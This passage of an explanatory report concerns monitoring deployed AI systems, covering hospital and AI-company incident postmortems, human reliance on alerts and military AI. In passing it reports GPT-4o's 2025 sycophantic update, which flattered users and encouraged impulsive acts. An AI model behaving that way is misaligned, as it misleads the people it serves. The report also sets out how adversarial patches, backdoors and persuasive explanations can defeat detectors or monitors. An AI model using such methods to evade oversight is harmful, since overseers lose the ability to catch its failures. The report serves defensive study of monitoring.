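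A fact-checking experiment helps to explain why. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, January 2026) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, which is dangerous when that confidence is misplaced, as it can be in fog or under attack.

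Permanent warnings that an AI can make mistakes are the simplest alternative, since they need no monitor. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it on 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated numbers from pictures with AI advice. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to follow the AI.

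The wording of a warning can matter, though. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute described an AI's reliability to participants in a simulated medical task as either an accuracy rate or a risk of error. The information was the same, but emphasising the risk did more to protect participants from the AI's bias. A label reading "wrong in 1 case in 5" may therefore work better than "80 per cent accurate". Users still can't tell from such a label which case is wrong. The main advantage of the targeted messages that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested is that they can point to specific cases.

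### Giving reasons

An alert that gives a reason, such as "snow on the ground, which was rare in training", seems more useful than a red border alone. The reason can help the operator judge how far the problem extends and whether another sensor would avoid it. But in experiments, explanations have often made people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that used several kinds of data and was wrong a quarter of the time. "Appropriate reliance" meant following correct advice and overriding wrong advice.

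| What participants saw | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|
| One overall recommendation | 61.8% |
| Separate advice from each kind of data as well | 63.1% |
| Explanations as well | 63.9% |
| Both additions | 66.9% |

The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, there was no detectable difference between the groups. This is the wrong kind of improvement for users of a monitor, because alerts are meant to change what they do when the AI fails. Across all groups, participants overrode about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, so they followed roughly three in five wrong recommendations. They would have scored 75 per cent by always following the AI.

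Details that people can check may work better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises a study in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. Liu, Lai and Tan let participants explore explanations by changing the inputs and seeing how the prediction changed. Participants found the AI more useful but didn't make better decisions. In the task about reoffending, they paid more attention to age and race and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

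Persuasive explanations can also work against a warning. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations, some of which defended a wrong answer as convincingly as possible. People trusted these wrong answers nearly as much as correct ones with ordinary explanations. Their trust was most vulnerable to these explanations on hard tasks, where people most need help and are least able to check the answers.

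An attacker who can influence the model's explanation of its answer doesn't need to disable the monitor, because a fluent defense of the answer may be enough to make the user dismiss the alert. Anthropic removes an agent's explanations before a second model reviews its actions for much the same reason. A similar precaution for users would be to take the reason for an alert from the monitor's own measurements and keep it visibly separate from anything the monitored model has written.

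### Showing the raw input and withholding the answer

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can show the AI's answer with a warning, or remove it and ask the person to decide alone. There is a good case for removing doubtful answers, which is called selective prediction, because a wrong answer can influence people even when they know it is doubtful. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in safety-critical work in which bad AI predictions made experts perform worse.

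*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a monitor would pass to a human for a better judgement. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on the 46 questions the model got right. It produced no meaningful gain on the 76 the model got wrong, where people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. Asking people to work on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't create the same imbalance.

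*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) gives more direct support for withholding an AI's doubtful prediction. In an experiment on conservation data, researchers varied what people learned when the AI passed a decision to them. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. A warning should therefore disclose the doubt, which prompts more care, and omit the prediction, which could bias the person.

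The result was less favourable with clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that could withhold its prediction for some of a patient's possible conditions. Withholding doubtful predictions partly offset the harm inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed significantly more conditions. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a weak sign that the condition was absent.

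The same mistake would be easy to make with the drone. If the system removed its boxes after an alarm, the screen would look the same as it does over an empty road. The operator would need an unmistakable sign that the detector is unreliable and that someone must search the video. When the alarm is false, hiding the boxes also deprives the operator of correct answers. If the alarm had a positive predictive value of 24 per cent, like that of the runway monitors, about three-quarters of the withheld answers would be right. Withholding answers suits monitors with few false alarms, or tasks that people can do nearly as well alone.

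Whichever option the designer chooses, the person needs something besides the AI's answer to judge by. The experiments on withholding don't isolate the effect of showing the raw input, but the field evidence suggests that showing it matters a great deal. Controllers could act before the alert because they could see the radar tracks. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict between two aircraft was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. People therefore need an alert more, but find it harder to act on, when they can't easily see the problem for themselves. The drone's alert should include the part of the video that caused it.

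## What hospitals, online services and practitioners report

In the experiments on warnings, a monitor alerted people when they should doubt an AI system. In most of the failures that hospitals and AI companies have described in detail, users noticed that something was wrong and told the people who maintained the system, often weeks after the problem began.

### A sepsis model in the first wave of COVID-19

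The hospital software company Epic Systems sells a widely used model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. The University of Michigan paused these alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now easily come from a virus, which is an example of concept drift.

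Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against the records of four hospital groups, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
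| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks later | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the number of alerts, which rose by 43 per cent in six weeks while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients with an alert had been 9 or 10 per cent in each of the eight weeks before the first case, so 11 per cent was already unusual and 15 per cent was clearly abnormal. An engineer who charted that one number might have had a week or two's warning. The warning would have been less clear at a single hospital, especially a small one, because the pattern varied more among small hospitals.

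The number of alerts can't show whether they were wrong, though. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. The cancellations explain only part of the change. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14 per cent of those who remained. The other 410 alerts a day must have been for very ill new patients, false alarms, or a mix of the two. More than a quarter of the patients in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so many of the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger but given the wrong reason.

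Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious. They may well be right, but neither publication reports what share of alerts were false before or after the change, or whether staff recognised any case of sepsis later because the alerts were off. Switching the model off was probably still reasonable, because even correct alerts disrupt work when staff are short, and many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection.

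Finlayson and colleagues also list the kinds of change that can mislead a medical model, and say who should look out for each. Many of them are known to somebody before they show up in the data:

- An update to the hospital's record software can change the definition of a variable that the model uses.
- A more sensitive blood test for heart damage changes the meaning of a detectable result.
- Surgeons' ink marks on the skin affect models that classify skin lesions, and how often surgeons make such marks varies.
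- After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests.

Someone schedules and manages each software update, so the IT department can warn the model's engineers before a drift detector has collected data from enough patients to detect the change. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend a committee that tracks such changes, monitors accuracy and runs a model silently in a new setting before anyone sees its output. Clinicians would report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and the committee would tell them what it did about each report. This advice comes from experience, and nobody has tested whether hospitals that follow it find problems sooner.

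### A second opinion on brain scans

The sepsis alerts went wrong for a whole hospital at once. A radiologist who uses AI has a different problem, which is to know whether its answer on the scan in front of them is one of the wrong ones. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. It works like this:

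1. The commercial software examines a scan and answers yes or no.
2. Five other models, which the researchers trained for the same task, examine the same scan and give their own answers.
3. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the software.
4. If all five agree, the radiologist can be more confident in the software's answer. If few agree, the radiologist should read the scan in the usual way, without relying on the software.

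After deployment, the monitor works without being given the correct answers and without access to the commercial product's internals, which the maker doesn't share with hospitals. Fang and colleagues tested it on 2,919 scans, using software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
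| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Fang and colleagues stress that the monitor and the software both failed in only 4 per cent of cases. But those 138 cases make up 23 per cent of the software's 592 errors. They were mostly very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding, where a radiologist would most want a warning. If every disagreement counted as an alarm, the monitor would catch 77 per cent of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 36 per cent. Its positive predictive value would be 35 per cent, meaning that about two alarms in three would be false, though this is still better than the runway monitors of Dario and colleagues managed.

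Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds. The monitor raises an alarm if the software reports bleeding and at most two of the five models agree, or if the software reports no bleeding and all five disagree. They then calculated the results for three settings that resemble their own emergency department, wards and outpatient clinics.

| Share of scans with bleeding | Software reports bleeding: false alarms | Same: gain in accuracy | Software reports no bleeding: false alarms | Same: gain in accuracy |
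|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (emergency) | 0.89% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 15% (wards) | 0.45% | 11% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5% (outpatients) | 0.14% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

The two halves of the table move in opposite directions because of base rates. Where bleeding is rare, a report of bleeding is more often wrong, so an alarm about that report is more often right. Among outpatients, a report of no bleeding is correct 98 per cent of the time, so most alarms about such reports are false. If the two percentages in the bottom right refer to the same scans, only about one in five of those alarms is correct. The alarms could still be worth having, since a missed bleed can kill and the radiologist has to look at the scan anyway.

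The gains are relative to the software's accuracy without the monitor, and they depend on radiologists correcting the errors that the monitor flags. Experiments with clinicians give some reason to doubt that radiologists always would. The test also did not measure whether radiologists would check less carefully when all five models agreed, which would be a mistake on the 138 scans where all the models failed.

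A hospital would also need a lot of data. Fang and colleagues trained their five models on up to 18,370 scans, and the benefit levelled off only after about 10,000. Results from monitors in routine use are even scarcer. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic's radiology team has put 17 algorithms into clinical practice since 2019 but has only recently focused on monitoring them, and that few reports of practical experience exist.

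### Six faults in Claude

Companies that run language models have far more users than a hospital and can change a model for all of them within hours. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of what can go wrong. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the computers that ran Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to the company's programming tool in March and April 2026.

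| What changed | Start | Days until the main fix | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August 2025 | 30 | Worse answers, for some people only |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August 2025 | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
| New code exposed a bug that could drop the most probable next word | 25 August 2025 | 10 (18 for one older model) | Odd answers that came and went |
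| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 34 | Less intelligent work |
| A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction told Claude to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 4 | Worse code |

In both periods users complained first, and Anthropic initially could not tell their complaints from the usual ones. Its own tests didn't show the decline in 2025 and at first didn't reproduce the one in 2026.

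Part of the reason is that the first fault affected only about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose that model normally gets 80 per cent of test questions right, and the fault cuts this to 40 per cent on the requests it affects. Overall accuracy then falls to 79.68 per cent, and it would take over 60,000 test questions to distinguish that fall from chance. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour 16 per cent were affected. At that rate, about 160 questions would be enough to detect the fall in accuracy.

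Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same person's next requests would probably go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while most got none. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misdirected message. A customer who sent one test prompt an hour to monitor the service, as in the experiments on hosted models, would at first have reached a wrong server only about once in five days.

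Other reasons were particular to language models or to Anthropic. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can succeed despite them. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. Anthropic also wasn't testing continuously on the live servers, and a test sent to a correctly configured machine can't reveal that customers' requests are going to a misconfigured one.

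The 2026 bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments hid it from the staff looking for it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

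The reduction in default reasoning was a different kind of failure, because no monitor could have determined whether users would want it. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and the company told users about the change, but it wrongly expected them to prefer the shorter waits.

To address these causes, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems, have more staff use the same version as customers, and release risky changes gradually. It also added a check for unexpected characters. That check is narrow, but it should raise very few false alarms, since Thai script hardly ever belongs in an answer to an English question. A broader set of tests found a 3 per cent drop with the brevity instruction, but Anthropic ran those tests only after the complaints.

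None of this warned the people who were relying on Claude's answers at the time. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, announced on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that engineers had identified the root causes. The full explanation followed five days later. Programmers could then use this information to decide which code from August to check again.

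### When the complaints or the measurements mislead

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming agent, though the result was less clear. After the company launched a new model for it on 15 September 2025, more and more users said that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product measurements showed a problem. The team put some of its best engineers on the question full time and found no single large fault.

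They did find several small ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Codex also lost accuracy each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and it was summarising in a growing share of sessions. Users had also connected more tools to it, which may have made their tasks harder.

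The most useful new instrument was an improved feedback command, which let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that had produced it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. The team also added a warning for users whose conversations had been summarized several times, telling them that accuracy may fall and that they should start a new conversation. This is one of the few alerts in these records that reaches end users when it matters and includes a fallback.

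The Codex case shows that user reports can be false alarms, or at least that the number of complaints is a poor guide to the fault. Complaints also spread from one user to another, and people who have read that a model is getting worse may blame it for an ordinary mistake.

Users can also approve of a model that is behaving badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the favourable test results and user response.

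The numbers were bound to mislead here, because people tend to rate a model highly when it agrees with them. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. A monitor based on the same ratings would have recorded the fault as an improvement.

Still, OpenAI corrected this failure faster than nearly all the others. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. One likely reason is that the update changed the model for everyone at once, so there were no unaffected users to dilute the evidence of a problem.

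Slow changes are harder to act on. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users had complained of an overfamiliar tone, and that a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count them. Use of the word had risen by 175 per cent, which didn't seem alarming. The company didn't trace the cause until after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. Training for the "Nerdy" personality setting had rewarded metaphors about creatures, and OpenAI withdrew the setting in March 2026.

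That setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and two-thirds of the goblins, so its answers mentioned goblins roughly 80 times as often as other answers did. A count broken down by setting would have revealed the source months earlier. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model had the habit too. The habit was harmless, but a worse fault could carry over to a new model in the same way.

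### What engineers say about their monitors

Workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 suggest that these companies' difficulties are common. Rao and colleagues gathered comments from about 200 outside experts and from staff of more than ten federal agencies, and compared them with 87 papers. Four of the problems they describe directly affect whether an alarm can be correct and useful.

- **Drift.** Participants asked how to detect that a model has become stale. They also asked what happens to the measurement of drift when engineers act on it quickly, since each repair changes the system that the next measurement describes.
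- **Ground truth.** Besides the usual delays and expense, much of what a language model writes has no reliable reference to compare it with.
- **Thresholds.** Some participants were unsure whether anyone had recorded how the system performed at the start. Without such a baseline, nobody can say how large a change should trigger a review.
- **Logs.** The parts of an AI system often run on different machines, and sometimes belong to different companies. Their records are hard to bring together, so an engineer may know that an answer was bad without knowing which part produced it. The Codex team's feedback command was a cure for exactly this.

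Participants were just as uncertain about staff, customers and users. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others said that customers may not pay for monitoring, that qualified staff are hard to find and that monitoring can invade users' privacy, which was also one of Anthropic's difficulties. One participant expected people to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they were unhappy, which would give a service that relies on users to notice failures a skewed sample of their experience.

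Rao and colleagues recorded which problems people raised, but didn't measure how common or serious each one is. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably also care about it more than most. Still, interaction between people and AI systems made up a larger share of practitioners' comments than of the papers' content, while the papers gave more attention to security. Researchers may be neglecting the part of monitoring that gives practitioners the most trouble.

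Engineers also get too many alarms. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that uses information from outside the model. It names alert fatigue as one of three main problems that practitioners have described in interviews and case studies. Engineers set thresholds without knowing what normal variation looks like, so too many alerts need no action, as with nurses' alarms.

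The other two problems make each alert slower to resolve. An engineer who gets one has to reconstruct what the whole system was doing at the time, and the knowledge needed is scattered across chat messages, old documents and colleagues' memories. For example, a typical home-made rule raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10 per cent, but the reason for choosing that threshold may be recorded only in the private notes of the person who set it.

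Leest and colleagues give an example from an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and a drift detector raises an alarm. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response:

1. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors. The engineer should wait.
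2. A competitor's sale has drawn younger customers away. The model needs retraining.
3. Someone changed the format of the data, and the model is receiving corrupted or outdated values. The data software needs repair.

To choose between these explanations, the engineer needs the marketing calendar, news of competitors, the error logs and a record of when each value was last updated. If the alert included these, it would take minutes to assess, when it might otherwise take hours.

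The survey sorts this kind of information by the part of the system it concerns, the aspect it describes and the form it is stored in, and identifies 20 recurring combinations. A company could use the scheme to find information it hasn't recorded. But the scheme is descriptive, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how many false alarms a marketing calendar would prevent. Collecting the information also takes work, and an outdated calendar could lead someone to dismiss a real failure as the effect of a campaign.

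### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. A maker must collect and analyse performance data throughout its system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the maker's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities.

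Under these rules, a European hospital in Michigan's position with a high-risk model would have to do roughly what Michigan did, and then tell others. But the Act sets no limit on false alarms or detection delay, and it exempts systems made only for military use, such as an army's drone.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

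The US FDA has traditionally concentrated on testing medical AI before it goes on sale. Fang and colleagues describe its more recent proposal to manage these products over their whole life, with continuous monitoring after release. The FDA published the proposal in January 2025 as draft guidance, which doesn't bind manufacturers. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of medical AI in actual use, which suggests it had not yet settled on a method. Fang and colleagues write that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored after hospitals install it.

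### Failures that nobody noticed

These records include only cases that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to publish. Undetected failures have no discovery date, so the delays of 4 to 34 days in Anthropic's two accounts exclude them, and the true average must be longer. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Companies that publish nothing may have fewer faults, or may just not disclose them.

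Visible faults are also over-represented. Users notice at once when an English answer contains Thai characters, but they may never find out that a plausible figure is incorrect. In the hospital, the nurses complained about too many sepsis alerts. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss patients, there would have been fewer alerts, and the nurses might have had nothing to report.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of shared monitoring for radiology AI, finds that hospitals often rely on informal comments from users, audits after the fact and reports of harm, all of which can miss a problem while it is developing. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* adds that people report only a small share of the problems they have with medical devices. That paper considers AI that would clear normal X-rays without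 any radiologist looking at them. This would remove the usual comparison between the AI's answer and the radiologist's, which is the main way of finding errors.

It suggests that radiologists should read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. Random checks can find failures that nobody has complained about, and they let the hospital estimate how many remain. If radiologists check 300 cleared X-rays and find no mistake, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the AI is wrong on fewer than 1 in 100. To be equally confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 checks with no mistake. If radiologists checked 300 a month and the AI wrongly cleared 1 patient in 500, they would have a 55 per cent chance of finding no error in a given month.

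## Military programmes, exercises and accidents

An AI's unnoticed mistakes are harder to find in war than in a hospital, where random checks can uncover them. An army can't search a whole valley for the trucks its drone missed, and the enemy is trying to hide them. Most armed forces also keep test results secret. The public evidence on monitors for military AI therefore consists mainly of advice, plans and a few experiments on attacks, along with the history of two older automated systems.

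### What makes the setting difficult

The attacker may be a state with the money and time to study a detector, and it can choose when to attack. Labelled data are scarce because few people have photographed the enemy's newest vehicles, and the contents of images taken over hostile ground are hard to confirm. Engineers therefore have little data for training or testing a monitor.

Communications can fail when they are most needed. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes a trial in Alaska of small, long-range attack drones designed to find their targets despite attempts to jam their signals. A monitor on such a drone still works under jamming, but its alert may never reach the operator, and a commander can't compare alerts from four drones that have all lost contact.

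Operators may have very little time to check an alert. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a panel at which Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which sells anti-drone weapons, stressed how much an operator's trust matters when a threat is seconds away. Hiatt has a product to sell, but arithmetic supports the point about time. A drone flying at 40 metres a second and first seen a kilometre away arrives in 25 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to check an alert against the raw picture uses 40 per cent of that time.

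Both kinds of error can also be very harmful. Suppose a monitor watches the software that aims a ship's guns at incoming drones. If it misses an attack on the software, the guns may ignore a real drone or fire at a friendly aircraft. If it switches the guns off because of a false alarm, the ship has no defence until somebody switches them back on. When a false alarm is nearly as harmful as a miss and attacks are rare, the threshold rule from signal detection theory requires very strong evidence before a shutdown. Weaker evidence can justify a milder fallback, such as checking a second sensor, so one monitor may need several thresholds.

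### The National Academies' advice to the Air Force

The most detailed public advice on these problems is *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter in the National Academies' 2023 report to the US Air Force. It treats ordinary computer security as the first line of defence, because an enemy who breaks into the network can alter the data, the model or the output directly. It recommends monitors mainly because of backdoors. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so the chapter advises the Air Force to make backdoors hard to insert and to build monitors that check the AI's performance while it runs and respond if performance drops.

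The National Academies also advise testing such a monitor by making the model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and checking that the monitor detects the change. This test is sensible, but it measures only the detection rate. To measure the false alarm rate, testers would also have to run the system for a long time without an attack. The advice covers backdoors that lower overall performance, but a backdoor that hides a single truck marked with an orange square on its bonnet would barely change the average.

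A second design, the watchdog, compares the AI's output with limits that engineers set in advance and takes control if the output crosses them. A watchdog on the drone could enforce a minimum altitude and a boundary on the map. It responds to the output whatever the cause, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. But it can't catch the AI's failure to detect a truck, because an output with no detections is within the limits.

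The chapter warns that guardrails can make a model less accurate, citing a drop in GPT-4's calibration. That evidence has little relevance to external monitors, because OpenAI measured the drop after further training of the model, and an external monitor leaves the model unchanged.

Three of the committee's findings set out how little was known in 2023:

- Most published attacks assume unrestricted access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have.
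- Researchers test defences on standard datasets and against known attacks, and such defences don't work against new ones.
- Nobody understands well how attacks affect people and AI working together.

The committee asked the Air Force to fund research on keeping systems working under attack, with options up to direct human intervention. It also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, presumably models held back until a war so that the enemy can't study them beforehand.

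### Rules on monitoring fielded systems

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon's testing director must evaluate whether weapons under that office's oversight have met standards for testing in realistic conditions, including attack by an adversary. Operators must get understandable feedback on a weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These provisions permit monitors, but most of the directive covers the period before a weapon enters service. The directive probably doesn't cover a drone that only films a road and reports what it finds.

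Allied rules are similarly general. NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Both call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on military AI, which isn't legally binding but which dozens of countries have endorsed. It mentions monitoring as a way to make sure that systems that keep learning don't lose their critical safety features. None of these documents sets a maximum false alarm rate or detection delay, or specifies who should receive an alert.

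Some advocacy groups want Congress to write stricter rules into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law doesn't clearly prevent AI weapons from engaging people without real human control. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks for safeguards in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

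### How practical are the attacks?

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, studied whether an enemy could use adversarial attacks in practice to hide something. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* concludes that such attacks are less of a risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies, because they are difficult to design and deploy and cheaper ways of hiding often work better.

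The first test measured how much an attacker needs to know. The target model sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. An attacker with a full copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the model nor its training data, and who had guessed its design wrongly, still cut it to 18 per cent by building a substitute model and attacking that. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection in this test, which weakens the National Academies' finding that attacks needing full access are unlikely to be practical. The National Academies committee itself notes that attacks can transfer from one model to another. However, this was a digital attack on a simple model, and the attacker could alter every pixel.

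Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence much like the battle reserve. The defender trains a separate model on each part of the training data and switches to another if someone steals the one in use. With three models, each was 10 to 12 per cent accurate under the attack by an outsider, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Spare models may be worth having if theft is likely, but each is weaker when labelled data are scarce.

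#### A Jeep in the desert

The field test was closer to the drone example. The researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep, drove it past buildings and through open desert, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detectors. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches could keep a detector from placing its box correctly at about 100 feet, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

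This seems to conflict with the 2021 experiment in which sheets on car roofs lowered the confidence of a detector viewing them from 60 metres (about 200 feet) up. Both results can be right, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, which varies with the camera and the size of the sheet as well as the height. The effect also depends on the detector, and RAND's were poorly matched to the task. None had a category for Jeeps, two weren't designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without an attack. A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs might have raised more alerts about the desert than about the patches.

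The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance from far away. They also argue that a moving vehicle couldn't hide even with a patch that worked 99 per cent of the time, because the detector would still identify it about once every 3.3 seconds (one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second). This argument is too optimistic, because neighbouring frames look alike and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Many systems also filter out momentary errors, and a single correct detection looks just like one. Even if each frame were independent, a system that waited for three detections in a row would find the vehicle only about once every nine hours.

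#### Radar and several sensors together

Radar images are harder to attack with printed patterns, so the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. A one-foot reflector on each vehicle cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score to 56, so the attack would work only until the defender noticed it. Reflectors also draw attention to the place someone wants to hide.

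Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors and running separate models on enlarged and reduced copies of the same picture. A patch is unlikely to fool every model at every scale, so disagreement between them can trigger a human review. The defence then also serves as a monitor, though, as usual, it is uncertain how often the models would disagree when nobody was attacking.

The study covers only attempts to hide objects, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't extend to decoys meant to overwhelm analysts with false detections, or to attacks delivered through a computer network. Using decoys may be easier than hiding objects, since decoys don't have to work from every angle.

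The best argument for monitors comes from the history of radio and radar in the Second World War. Each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices, and the advantage went to whichever side was quicker to recognise that a device had stopped working and replace it. For AI, Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They give no typical time for noticing the attack, which depends on luck, how often somebody makes spot checks, and statistical alerts.

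### SABER: building a team of attackers

*SABER*, DARPA's page for its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness research programme, says that "theoretical" attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA concludes, more cautiously than RAND, that the risks remain largely unknown. The lack of a demonstration could mean that the attacks don't work in battle, that nobody has tried hard enough, or that they have worked and the victims didn't notice. DARPA (2025) told prospective contractors that there was no red-teaming of AI, meaning tests by people who play the enemy, in operational conditions.

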